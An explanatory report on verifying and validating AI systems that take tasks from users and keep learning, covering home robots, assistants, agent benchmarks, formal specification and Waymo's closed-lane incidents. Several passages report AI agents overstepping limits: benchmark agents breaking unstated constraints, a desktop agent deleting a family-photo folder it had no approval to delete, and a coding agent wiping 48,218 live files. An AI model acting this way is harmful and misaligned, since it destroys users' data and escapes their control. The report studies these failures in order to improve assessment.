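# Verification and Validation of AI Systems That Take Tasks from Users and Keep Learning After Deployment

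## Verification, validation and the systems now put to them

Before releasing a system, engineers verify that it meets its stated requirements and validate that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve what users need in real use. The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the difference as two questions in 1984, according to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: am I building the product right, and am I building the right product? Spacecraft, cars and industrial software go through both checks, which work best when the designers know what the product is for and where people will use it. Household robots and digital assistants take their tasks from their users, work in places their designers never saw, and may change with use. It is an open question how much of the existing procedure applies to them.

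A product can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a company's written requirement is that its smoke alarm must sound at 85 decibels within twenty seconds of smoke reaching the sensor, and every alarm it makes does so. The alarm passes verification. But in real kitchens it also goes off whenever somebody makes toast, and after a month most owners have taken the battery out, so it fails validation. More checking against the written requirement would not have found the problem, because the requirement doesn't cover false alarms.

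Verification and validation use much the same techniques. NASA's handbook for systems engineers lists four for verification: analysis with mathematical models, demonstration, inspection and test. Engineers verify a system against its approved requirements, with instruments, in a controlled environment, but they validate it under realistic conditions, with typical users, against a document that describes how people will operate it. *System Validation*, an article by Faisandier and Adcock in the Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK, an online handbook for the profession), breaks a validation action into steps. The engineer picks the element to check, identifies a reference that defines the expected result, obtains an actual result, compares the two, and decides whether the match is good enough. Someone therefore has to know the expected result before the check begins, and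 much of the trouble with the newer systems starts with this requirement.

### Environment, system, property

Verification can go as far as mathematical proof, and the notation for this is short. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, starts from

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is the system, or an abstract model of it, and P is a property it ought to have. In one of Wing's examples M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to keep out of each other's way, and P is freedom from deadlock, the state in which the parts all wait for one another for ever. A proof covers every possible run of the program, where testing covers only the runs somebody tried. If the property doesn't hold, the attempt at a proof may turn up a counterexample, a particular input or run on which M breaks P, and then the engineers know what to fix.

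Few systems run alone, so there is a third letter:

E, M ⊨ P

Verification aims to show that a system M and its environment E together satisfy a property P. The environment is everything outside the system that it senses, acts on or is affected by, including people. If M is a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. If M is a control system, E is a model of the surroundings that respond to its commands and give it new readings. For a self-driving car, E has to include traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings, and P might be safety.

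The statement is conditional. As Wing points out, anyone trying to prove it has to assume that E and P are correct, though the attempt may lead them to revise either one. If the smoke-alarm company had proved that its alarm never sounds without a fire, using an E with no toaster in it, the proof would be valid, but toasters would still set off the alarm and owners would still take out the batteries. Validation can therefore be seen as the check on E and P, which verification assumes are correct. Consistent with this reading, Faisandier and Adcock warn that a compliant result can become non-compliant if the environment changes, and that nobody should treat any result as definitive until the complete system runs in its real surroundings.

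For a machine-learned model on its own, Wing replaces E with D, the data, which must include unseen data. This makes the reasoning more circular, because the assumptions an engineer would write down about unseen data are probably the same ones that went into building the model.

### A robot told to tidy up, an assistant told to pay the bills

A taskable system works out its own behaviour to achieve a task its user sets after delivery. For example, a robot told to "tidy up" has to survey the room, decide what is out of place, and plan a series of actions that nobody at the factory wrote down. A washing machine is not taskable, because an engineer wrote every programme its owner can choose. Srivastava and Fainekos, in *Safety Beyond Verification*, use the term for systems of this kind, usually agents that plan a sequence of decisions, and they name household robots and digital assistants as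 the cases to worry about.

The robot is close to being a product. In October 2025, 1X, a California robot maker with Norwegian roots, opened orders for NEO, a humanoid about 168 centimetres tall that weighs about 30 kilograms. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month with later delivery, and promised that it would fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms. For early owners, it can do basic tasks such as opening the door to guests and fetching items. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default. If it can't do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it through the chore remotely while it learns. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, adds that the employee sees through the cameras in the robot's head and that each session improves NEO's base AI model. Owners can refuse to let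 1X use their data this way.

Fortune (2025) noted that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. In January 2026, 1X presented a model that generates a short video of how the requested task should look and then converts the video into movements. The company says this lets the robot handle objects and tasks that nobody has shown it. SMARTmania reported that the model needs twelve seconds of computation for five seconds of movement and that pouring is still a weak point. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in April, with robots going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and customer shipments planned for 2026. Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, a Swedish news item about the company's founder from late 2026, did not confirm that deliveries had begun. NEO is therefore good evidence of what a company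 plans to sell, but not yet of how thousands of such robots behave in customers' homes.

The assistant acts only through software. It has a memory and access to its user's email, files and payment accounts, so although it can't knock over a vase, it can empty an account. When the user types "Pay what I owe this month," it has to find the bills in the inbox, work out which are genuine, leave out those the user has already paid or is disputing, and then move money.

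### Four levels of learning

Either system may also change as people use it. Continual learning is change in a deployed system's behaviour caused by its own experience. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of continual learning from a frozen system. To see how the levels differ, suppose the assistant's user mentions that the landlord has a new bank account.

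A frozen system carries nothing over from one interaction to the next, so the user would have to give the new account number with every request. With in-context learning, the number stays in the context window, the text the model reads before each response, and affects every later answer in that conversation. It is lost when the session ends. With storage-based learning, the assistant writes the number to an external store and retrieves it the next month. Chatbot memory features work this way, as do agents that edit their own files or keep a library of saved skills. With parameter-based learning, the model's own parameters change. After a year of users correcting payment details, the assistant might have become more likely to accept a changed account number from anyone.

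Changes to a model's parameters are the hardest to undo and the least common. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. In-context learning is widely used and chatbot memory is an ordinary product feature, while Pacchiardi and colleagues describe parameter changes after deployment as an area of active research. According to the Oxford post, frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale in January 2026.

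The levels combine, and the two that outlast a session can work separately for each user or feed a single shared model. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases, since these don't adapt continuously and by themselves. This makes NEO hard to classify. Its memory, which retains information to personalise its responses, looks like storage-based learning. But it seems to learn new chores mostly through updates to a shared model, which expert sessions in many homes improve. According to the launch announcement, its abilities grow with each software update. Owners may find it hard to tell the two kinds of change apart, because the robot could start folding towels differently without anything in their own home having caused it.

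The system state z(s, t) is everything inside the system that affects its next action after turn t of session s, including parameters, stored memory and current context. The system's output for an input x is a draw from the probability distribution p(· | z(s, t), x). In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on x. In any other system, the same request can get a different distribution of answers from one day to the next, so M in Wing's notation has to be indexed by time.

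### What the designer no longer knows

Srivastava and Fainekos (2024) argue that the classical procedure runs into trouble even before learning becomes a factor. In conventional engineering, they observe, limited functionality yields safety. The designers know what the product is for, so they can write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and must never do, and rework the design until it complies. This works for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The designers of a taskable system may not know what objective a user will have in mind. They know even less about what behaviour to expect, since the behaviour depends on the objective. They also don't know where the system will be used.

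This affects every term in Wing's statement. Much of P can't be specified without the objective, and much of E can't be specified without the place. Srivastava and Fainekos argue that the software a company has at design time is also the wrong object to use as M. That software is the planning code, which produces the controller only after the user has made a request. The controller is the part of the system that turns what it senses into actions, and it fits one request in one set of surroundings.

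Srivastava and Fainekos state explicitly that a system can defeat the assumption that designers know its expected behaviour beforehand even if it never changes after deployment, and that their argument also covers systems with no machine learning. Suppose a company ships two identical robots, whose software never changes, to two flats, and the user in each says "tidy up". In one flat the cushions on the floor belong on the sofa, while in the other the dog sleeps on them. The same software produces two different sequences of actions, and nobody at the company wrote or reviewed either. Even if the company erased the robots' memory every night, it would still not know what users would ask for next.

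Designers can still verify physical properties that should hold across every task and every home, such as maximum speeds and accelerations. 1X's order page lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, no pinch points in the joints, and a head injury criterion (a crash-test measure of how badly a blow would hurt someone's head) below 250. These limits are useful, but a robot can stay within all of them while it sweeps a strip of heart tablets into the bin with the sweet wrappers. Srivastava and Fainekos make the same point with a hospital robot. Showing that it moves safely doesn't establish whether it could take critical medication to the wrong room, or whether staff could rely on it in an emergency.

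In their view, engineers also can no longer rely on units of the same model being alike. A driver who feels odd vibrations while braking can stop at a local garage, and the mechanic can usually help because cars of one model are alike and have a finite number of parts. A robot that has adapted to one household may differ from every other robot of its model, so an engineer could spend weeks assessing it and learn little about the robot next door. This part of the argument depends on adaptation, so it is weaker for systems that don't keep learning, though their tasks and surroundings would still differ from one owner to the next.

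The paper is short and argues from examples, not experiments. A taskable system does part of the work that users used to do themselves, and nobody has checked that part. This answers the obvious objection that designers have always sold products without knowing what buyers would do with them. The makers of spreadsheet programs didn't know what users would calculate, but users write the formulas themselves, and the makers can check in advance that the program computes any given formula correctly.

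Designers seem to be only partly ignorant of what their systems will be asked to do. 1X, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, knows roughly which chores it is selling. SMARTmania reports that the company has blocked cooking entirely at first, which is a traditional way to limit scope and probably wise. It is harder to limit where the robots are used. Figure, another Californian maker, tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. According to Market Business News, they completed 56% of the trials, up from 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. That is quick progress, but the robots still did not complete nearly half the trials in the kind of place they are meant for.

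### Whether the definitions survive

A separate criticism from within systems engineering is that current practice relies on a system's behaviour staying the same throughout its lifetime, whereas engineers build learning systems so that their behaviour will evolve. On this view, the mismatch makes existing ways of planning and carrying out verification and validation ineffective, and extending them won't be enough. NASA relies on this assumption when it has its engineers perform the verification programme only once, however many flight units they build, as long as the design doesn't change. Each unit then gets only a smaller acceptance check, mainly for workmanship. This is sensible for spacecraft parts, but ten thousand assistants that share one design, each with its own user's history in memory, can come to behave differently even if nobody changes the design.

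According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, AI evaluators also test the version about to be released and assume the results describe what every user will encounter. Their position paper proposes studying how a system's behaviour changes as it learns.

The objections to learning and to taskability are independent and need different remedies. A thermostat that learns when its household gets up has a known objective but changing behaviour, so freezing its learning would resolve the objection. Freezing can't help with a tidying robot that is already frozen. The same request in the same room will always produce the same distribution of likely actions, but the robot's designers never saw the objective it was given.

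Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, another SEBoK article, keeps the high-level definitions of verification and validation unchanged and treats the AI part as a subsystem. Engineers verify and validate it, along with its interfaces to everything else, as they would any other subsystem. But the methods have to change, because engineers often lack an oracle, a way to determine the correct output for a given input. Behaviour on untested inputs is also highly uncertain, and there is no settled way to measure how much of an AI component a set of tests has covered. A system that learns online needs monitoring, and somebody has to make sure its exploration doesn't lead into unsafe states.

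Pullum seems right about the wording. The standard definitions, as they appear in Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), call for objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements and, in validation, the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". They do not dictate who specifies the requirements or when. Srivastava and Fainekos keep the old checks for physical safety, so the two camps disagree less than their titles suggest.

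The subsystem picture fits badly because a subsystem ordinarily gets its requirements from the designers of the larger system, while the planning part of the tidying robot gets many of its requirements from the user. The phrase "specific intended use" is also hard to apply, because at release designers can specify only kinds of use, not a particular living room. Faisandier and Adcock describe a systems engineering procedure that comes close to handling this, called operational validation, in which engineers check the complete system in its real context of use. They note that users often run acceptance tests under their own local conditions. But such checks still compare results with requirements that somebody settled beforehand, and an owner who says "tidy up" has specified very little.

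## Stating the requirement when the user chooses the task

In conventional engineering, engineers start defining the property P by asking the people who will pay for the product, operate it or depend on it what they need. They write down the answers and describe how people will use the product. According to *Technical Requirements Definition*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, they then turn each need into measurable "shall" statements. For example, a requirement that a rocket's thrust controller shall control pitch and yaw becomes a requirement that it shall swivel the engine by at most 9 degrees, give or take 0.1, plus others for speed and force.

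Reviewers then check that every requirement traces back to an agreed need and forward to a test that an engineer can run on the finished product. Everyone with a stake in the product reads the list and removes defects. Once the customer and the other main parties agree, the engineers baseline the requirements, so that nobody can change them without a formal process. NASA's software handbook also suggests letting people try an incomplete version of the product, since they often can't tell from a document whether they want what it describes.

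This procedure allows for people expressing themselves poorly. NASA warns that designers who rely only on the requirements they received may misinterpret them and build something the customer doesn't want, so it tells designers to keep talking to the customer. The procedure still assumes that somebody knows the goal before the design is finished, that the engineers can reach that person, and that the goal will stay much the same once the product is in use.

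The owner of a tidying robot may form a goal only ten seconds before stating it, with no engineer there to ask about it. The manufacturer can interview a thousand prospective owners and learn that they want tidy living rooms, but it can't trace a requirement to a goal that nobody has formed yet. Srivastava and Fainekos add that users typically express their intent inaccurately, and that something then has to translate the instruction into a goal and a set of costs. In a taskable system, the software does this translation, usually in seconds, and nobody reviews the result.

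### Two instructions taken apart

The robot's owner might say "Tidy the living room, but leave my desk alone", and the assistant's user might type "Clear out my old files, but keep anything to do with tax". Each instruction contains a goal and one explicit limit, but it also depends on limits that the user didn't think to mention and would insist on if asked.

| | Tidy the living room | Clear out my old files |
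|---|---|---|
| Goal | Things that are out of place go back where they belong | Files the user no longer needs stop taking up space |
| Explicit limit | Nothing on the desk moves | No tax document disappears |
| Unstated limits | The half-finished jigsaw stays in one piece, and the heart tablets stay out of the bin | The only copy of a photograph survives, and files that colleagues still use stay where they are |

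None of these entries would pass a NASA review, because an engineer couldn't verify them as written. "Old" would need a definition such as "not opened by anyone for 24 months". The engineer can test that definition, but it is probably wrong for this user, who hasn't opened the photographs of the children for six years and would be distraught to lose them. The user could give a better definition after some thought, but people buy an assistant partly to avoid that effort.

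The company can't work out one definition of a task for all users, because two households can need contradictory requirements from the same words. In one flat a toddler has started to climb, so tidying the living room has to include moving the grandfather's medicine from the coffee table to a high shelf. Next door, a grandfather who uses a wheelchair lives alone, and the same rule would be dangerous because he can't reach anything higher than the coffee table.

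The company could write a rule that depends on who lives in the flat, but the robot would then have to know who lives there. A home with both a toddler and a man in a wheelchair would also need a locked box, which no rule mentions. Files raise the same problem, since one freelancer has to keep old client documents for years while another has signed a contract to destroy them.

The right answer can also change within a single home. The toddler's parents didn't need the high shelf a year earlier. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Machine Learning to Robotics* that robots in the physical world can't assume their goals and specifications will stay fixed.

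### Completing the task and avoiding side effects

A system can fail these requirements in two ways, and a check for one can miss the other. One is to fail at the task itself, as Srivastava and Fainekos's hospital robot would if it took critical medication to the wrong room. The robot may drive perfectly and hand over the right box, but the patient who needs it goes without. To detect this, somebody has to compare the room the robot went to with the room the nurse meant. If the robot misunderstood the instruction, a delivery log won't show the error, because it will record a successful delivery to the room the robot was aiming for.

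*User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a household cleaning robot with the opposite problem. It correctly identifies the owner's goal and cleans the floor, but it also sprays water on the power sockets. Saisubramanian calls such results negative side effects, which are unexpected and undesirable consequences of a system's actions that arise because the specification is incomplete. An evaluation that scores only the cleanliness of the floor will not detect them.

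If g is the goal and k is the full set of limits, stated or not, the user's requirement is g ∧ k, meaning that both must hold. The hospital robot fails to meet g, while the cleaning robot meets g but violates k. An assessor therefore needs to measure g and k separately. Averaging the results would be misleading, because a very clean floor doesn't make up for a wet socket.

### What agents do when the instruction has gaps

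*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took both measurements on software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. It adapted 48 office and programming tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a folder. Each task had one complete instruction and six defective ones, in which the goal, the context or the limits were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that pass information to a model and execute its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if the agent did the work, as compliant if it kept to the limits in the complete instruction, and as a success only if it did both.

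| Instruction | Completed | Compliant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a goal usually fails to finish the task, and the user notices. When the limits were missing, the agents finished as often as before, but every completed run broke a limit. Counting only finished tasks would therefore show no difference between the first and last rows.

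The 4.7% probably overstates what happens when a user merely forgets to mention something. In the scheduling task that Huang and colleagues print as an example, the version without limits drops the ban on opening protected profiles, but it also includes an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". This in effect invited the agents to break a rule they couldn't see. The row with ambiguous limits has a similar weakness, because the descriptions of some forbidden tools made them sound relevant to the task. But the direction of the result is believable, and it agrees with the findings of an experiment with a different design.

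In that experiment, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance job, many of which consist of deleting something old, such as stale branches, expired files or last month's build. They kept the job and the correct action fixed and varied only the wording, in 2,208 prompts. The prompts differed in how clearly they specified the action and its target, and in whether they placed the job on a contained system or on a shared one where mistakes spread. The prompts that were vaguest about the target used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several objects.

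Across five combinations of model and harness, the agent changed something it shouldn't have or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. How exactly the prompt identified the object mattered most. When the prompt identified it exactly, 67.9% of these runs were safe successes. When the prompt was vaguest, only 8.6% were safe successes, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Higher stakes barely affected how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

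The agents ran in simulated environments without human confirmation, and several of the models were small, so these are not accident rates for products in use. Newer models may guess less often. Even so, "clear out my old files" is near the vague end of this scale, and an assessor should test several wordings of it before trusting a result from one.

### Asking the user

The obvious repair is for the system to ask. Too many questions would make it useless, so it needs a way to decide which are worth asking. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve what it does next. The standard measure for this is information gain,

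H(g) − E[H(g | a)]

where H is the uncertainty about the goal g, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after an answer a. Suppose the assistant considers two meanings of "old" equally likely: files that nobody has opened for two years, and files that a newer version has replaced. The uncertainty is one bit, and a single question removes it.

The calculation covers only the meanings the system has already listed. If none of them treats family photographs as special, a question about photographs has an information gain of zero, and the assistant won't ask it. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. Agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, since they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant, but they didn't ask more consistently as the intention became vaguer or when a mistake would do more damage.

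Nobody answered the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instruction. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing.

Users are also poor at answering permission requests. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of them. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, but someone who has approved many in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

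Even reading a permission request carefully may not protect the user. In early 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's desktop agent to organise his wife's computer. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and Davidov agreed, but a folder with 15 years of family photographs vanished. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that its script had deleted a folder it took to be empty, a deletion Davidov had not approved. He restored the files through Apple's online storage.

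An assessor can look for both failures in the system's logs. A harmful action taken without first asking the user suggests that the system never considered the relevant limit. If the system did ask, but then did something other than what the user approved, as in Davidov's case, the permission step isn't controlling its actions.

### Learning limits from feedback

Users who can't list their limits beforehand can at least object when a system breaks one. Saisubramanian describes a method in three steps. The robot first gathers feedback about side effects, for example when the owner shouts as water hits a socket. From this it learns a model that predicts which other actions would have similar effects, so the owner doesn't have to complain about every socket in the flat. It then plans its cleaning to avoid those actions without cleaning much worse, perhaps by using a dry cloth near the wall.

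Some side effects depend only on what the robot is doing at the moment, and a table of situations and actions is enough to record them. Others depend on what happened earlier, so the robot needs a finite state machine, a small model that keeps track of the relevant history. For example, wiping the kitchen counter is harmless unless the robot has just used the same cloth on the bathroom floor.

Since the owner can object only after something has gone wrong, Saisubramanian reserves the method for side effects that aren't catastrophic. It suits muddy footprints much better than water in a socket, which may injure someone the first time. The method also works only if the owner notices the side effect. A user who won't look for a deleted contract until next April gives no feedback before then, and the assistant could easily treat the lack of complaints as approval.

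The robot may also learn the wrong rule, because many rules can fit the same few corrections. Saisubramanian warns that a system often learns a proxy, which matches the feedback so far but isn't the rule the person had in mind. If every socket in the flat has a white plastic cover, the robot might learn to keep water away from white rectangles. Its behaviour will look correct until the owner moves to a house with brass sockets. More tests in the old flat won't reveal the mistake, so an assessor has to change details the owner doesn't care about, such as the colour of the covers, and see whether the behaviour changes too. To catch proxies earlier, Saisubramanian's group has also developed a method in which the system generates explanations of what it has learned, a human tester judges them, and the system adjusts before it finishes learning.

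### Translating instructions into formal rules

A correction doesn't give an engineer anything to prove. For this, the instruction has to become a formula, and researchers usually choose linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how facts change over a sequence of moments. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment", X means "at the next moment" and U means "until". The robot's instruction becomes

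F(room_tidy) ∧ G(¬desk_disturbed)

or "at some moment the room is tidy, and at no moment does anything disturb the desk". An engineer can put a formula like this in the place of P in M ⊨ P. The hard part is getting there from ordinary speech, and language models now do most of this work.

In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) split translation into three steps and measured each one. Their system first finds the phrases that describe facts or actions, then translates the logic that connects them, and finally matches each phrase to something in the world, a step called grounding. The best translator got the logic right 100% of the time on their three new datasets. But in a simulated warehouse, where "the long chair" meant an object labelled as a bench, the best model grounded only 34.4% of the phrases correctly. With the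 best component at every step, between 46% and 60% of the complete translations were correct. The models were small and are now well out of date, but "tidy" and "old" are also harder to ground than "the long chair".

A wrong formula can look right. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The best model was right on 83% of its first attempts. Across all the models, only 17% of the translations were right for one short requirement, that operators may override a system manually except under two conditions.

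The assistant's instruction has the same form, because it may delete old files except those to do with tax. The typical mistake would produce

G((old ∧ ¬tax) → may_delete)

which reads "whenever a file is old and not a tax file, the assistant may delete it". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. For a tax file the left side is false, so the formula is true whatever the assistant does, including deleting the tax return. The user's limit needs a formula of its own:

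G(tax → ¬may_delete)

A program that checked the first formula would report no violation while the tax records disappeared, so running it would not reveal the mistranslation. An assessor can instead write a short sequence of events that the user would clearly object to, such as the deletion of last year's tax return, and evaluate the formula on it. If the formula is true for that sequence, the translation is wrong. English and colleagues give each formula in their collection one sequence that satisfies it and one that violates it, which makes this check automatic.

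Asking the user to approve the formula is much less reliable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, to judge whether a set of rules in a related logic would keep a simulated player out of harm and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, and they tended to approve rules whether or not the rules were valid. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) notes that a tool will still apply a property that somebody has misunderstood. A preview seems more promising, since it resembles the trial versions in NASA's software handbook. For example, the user could see the twenty largest files that the assistant is about to delete and object to any of them. But users would probably approve a preview of four thousand file names as quickly as any other permission request.

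Translation is improving. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a formula through a series of questions to a language model and estimates how uncertain each answer is. When the uncertainty is high, it queries a second model and, if necessary, the user, so it combines formal rules with the first repair. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) replace free text generation with a fixed set of questions that have predefined answers. On three benchmarks, their translator matched or beat the best language models that run locally, using as little as a tenth of the computing time and energy. This should make translation practical on a robot, though the words in the formula still have to refer to the right things in the room.

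A correct and explicit limit can still fail if the system is wrong about what its actions will affect. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a programming agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the originals. When the agent cleaned out the test folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes.

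### Would a general list of prohibitions be enough?

A company could reasonably reply that most of this is unnecessary, because it doesn't need to know what "tidy" means to each owner if it can forbid everything seriously harmful. It could prohibit getting water on sockets, putting medicine in the bin, deleting anything permanently, and paying a new account without confirmation. It can write such a list before release, test it in the ordinary way, and apply it in every home alongside the limits on speed and force.

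Companies should write this list, which covers harms that nearly everybody would object to, so that users don't have to remember to mention them. The wet socket belongs on it. A rule that the assistant must move files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them would have spared Davidov his fright, and the assistant could follow it without knowing which files are precious. Rules against irreversible actions seem especially useful because they give users time to discover limits they never stated.

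But a robot can't use the list to work out which room the nurse meant. Carrying medicine to room 12 could be right for one patient and kill another, and no ban on a type of action separates the two cases. Ji and colleagues found that when agents acted on the prompts that were vaguest about the object, they usually acted on a wrong one, which suggests that this kind of failure is common when an instruction doesn't make its object clear.

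Longer lists also forbid things that some users need. A ban on moving medicine protects the man in the wheelchair, but it also stops the system from moving tablets out of the toddler's reach. The freelancer who has promised to destroy client documents needs permanent deletion, and keeping the files in a holding folder for a month would breach the contract.

General rules with a blank in them can handle some of these cases. "Deliver medication only to the patient named in the prescription" applies in every hospital, and the name comes from the hospital's records. "Keep medicine where the people who need it can reach it and children can't" applies to both flats, but the owner has to tell the robot who lives there. Before release, the company can verify that the robot obeys such a rule for any entry in the blank, but it can't verify that the entry is correct.

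The remaining limits are specific to one user and one task, such as not disturbing the jigsaw on the living-room floor. No company would think to include a blank for that on a form. Srivastava and Fainekos regard generating such limits from a user's intent, with the user's feedback, as a major open question, and the system would then have to enforce them while it works. For now, the owner has to mention the jigsaw or the robot has to ask.

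## Setting limits on the environment

Even after the owner has mentioned the jigsaw, the robot has to protect it in a particular room, along with whatever else is there that afternoon. The room is part of the environment, E in the formula E, M ⊨ P, and a proof takes E for granted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists a false assumption about the environment as one of two ways a verified system can still fail in practice.

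Engineers therefore try to write these assumptions down. The operational design domain is the list of conditions under which a system is meant to work, and the makers of driverless cars rely on it heavily. In 2018 California let Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, test cars with nobody at the wheel. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with 65 mph limits, by day and night, inside an area marked on a map.

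An assessor takes test scenarios from this list, such as driving on a rural road at night. The list also sets the limits of any guarantee. If it doesn't include snow, the company hasn't promised anything about how the car drives in a blizzard, and a million faultless miles in Phoenix are no evidence of how it would.

California DMV's current regulation, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a manufacturer to name the domain in which its cars will drive themselves and certify that they are designed to be incapable of doing so outside it. The manufacturer must also name the conditions its cars can't handle reliably (the regulation's examples include snow, black ice and construction zones) and describe how a car will respond to them, such as by handing control to a remote driver or pulling out of traffic and stopping. Before applying to carry the public, makers of ordinary cars must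 test them for at least 50,000 autonomous miles throughout the domain.

### Driverless taxis in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), and these differences turned out to be the weak point.

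In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company stopped freeway rides, updated the software and resumed them over the summer.

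On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 entries into closed lanes since the start of October. Three occurred on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its cars' operating limits to keep them away from closures.

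The November entries caused no collisions or injuries, and the cars still work on city streets. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. That result is consistent with the November entries, because a rare condition inside the domain has little effect on an average over the whole domain.

The regulation names construction zones, so nobody had overlooked them. They are difficult because a crew can create one overnight on a road that was open that afternoon, and the car has to detect it. The car must also respond appropriately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that, in April 2026, detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. An assessor should therefore check separately whether a system can detect that it has left its domain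 and whether it then does what its makers said it would.

### Who can withdraw part of a home

On the day of the flood, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to exclude fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It could do this within hours because it owns all the cars. Public officials can shrink the domain too. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive. Local emergency officials can close an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

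It is much less clear who would set these limits in a private home. A robot maker can block a task everywhere, as 1X has done with cooking, and can follow ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots. But it can't know that the nursery in a particular flat is unsafe this week without seeing inside. The owner can see the nursery and shut the door, but doesn't have the maker's incident reports, which show that the same model has pulled over three changing tables in other homes. One of them has to tell the other what they know. A visiting grandmother may have neither kind of information and no way to keep the robot out of her bedroom.

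The user can revoke the assistant's access to a payment account, the bank can block a payment, and the company can switch off payments for everyone. Other people affected by the assistant's actions have less control. For example, a colleague who works from files in the user's folder can't exclude those files from a clear-out the user has ordered.

### Counting the homes

Withdrawing a condition requires somebody to have described it. Suppose an assessor describes homes by twenty features, such as floor covering, lighting, pets and the age of the youngest resident, and allows each feature five values. The number of possible combinations is

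5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625

or about 9.5 × 10¹³. At one test a second, day and night, testing them all would take about three million years.

Most failures probably don't depend on all twenty features. A robot may slip because the floor is both polished and wet, regardless of which pets the household keeps. In pairwise testing, the assessor only makes sure that every pair of values from two different features occurs together in at least one run. The 190 pairs of features have 25 pairs of values each, which gives 4,750 pairs of values to cover. Each run sets all twenty features and covers 190 of these pairs, so the assessor needs at least 25 runs.

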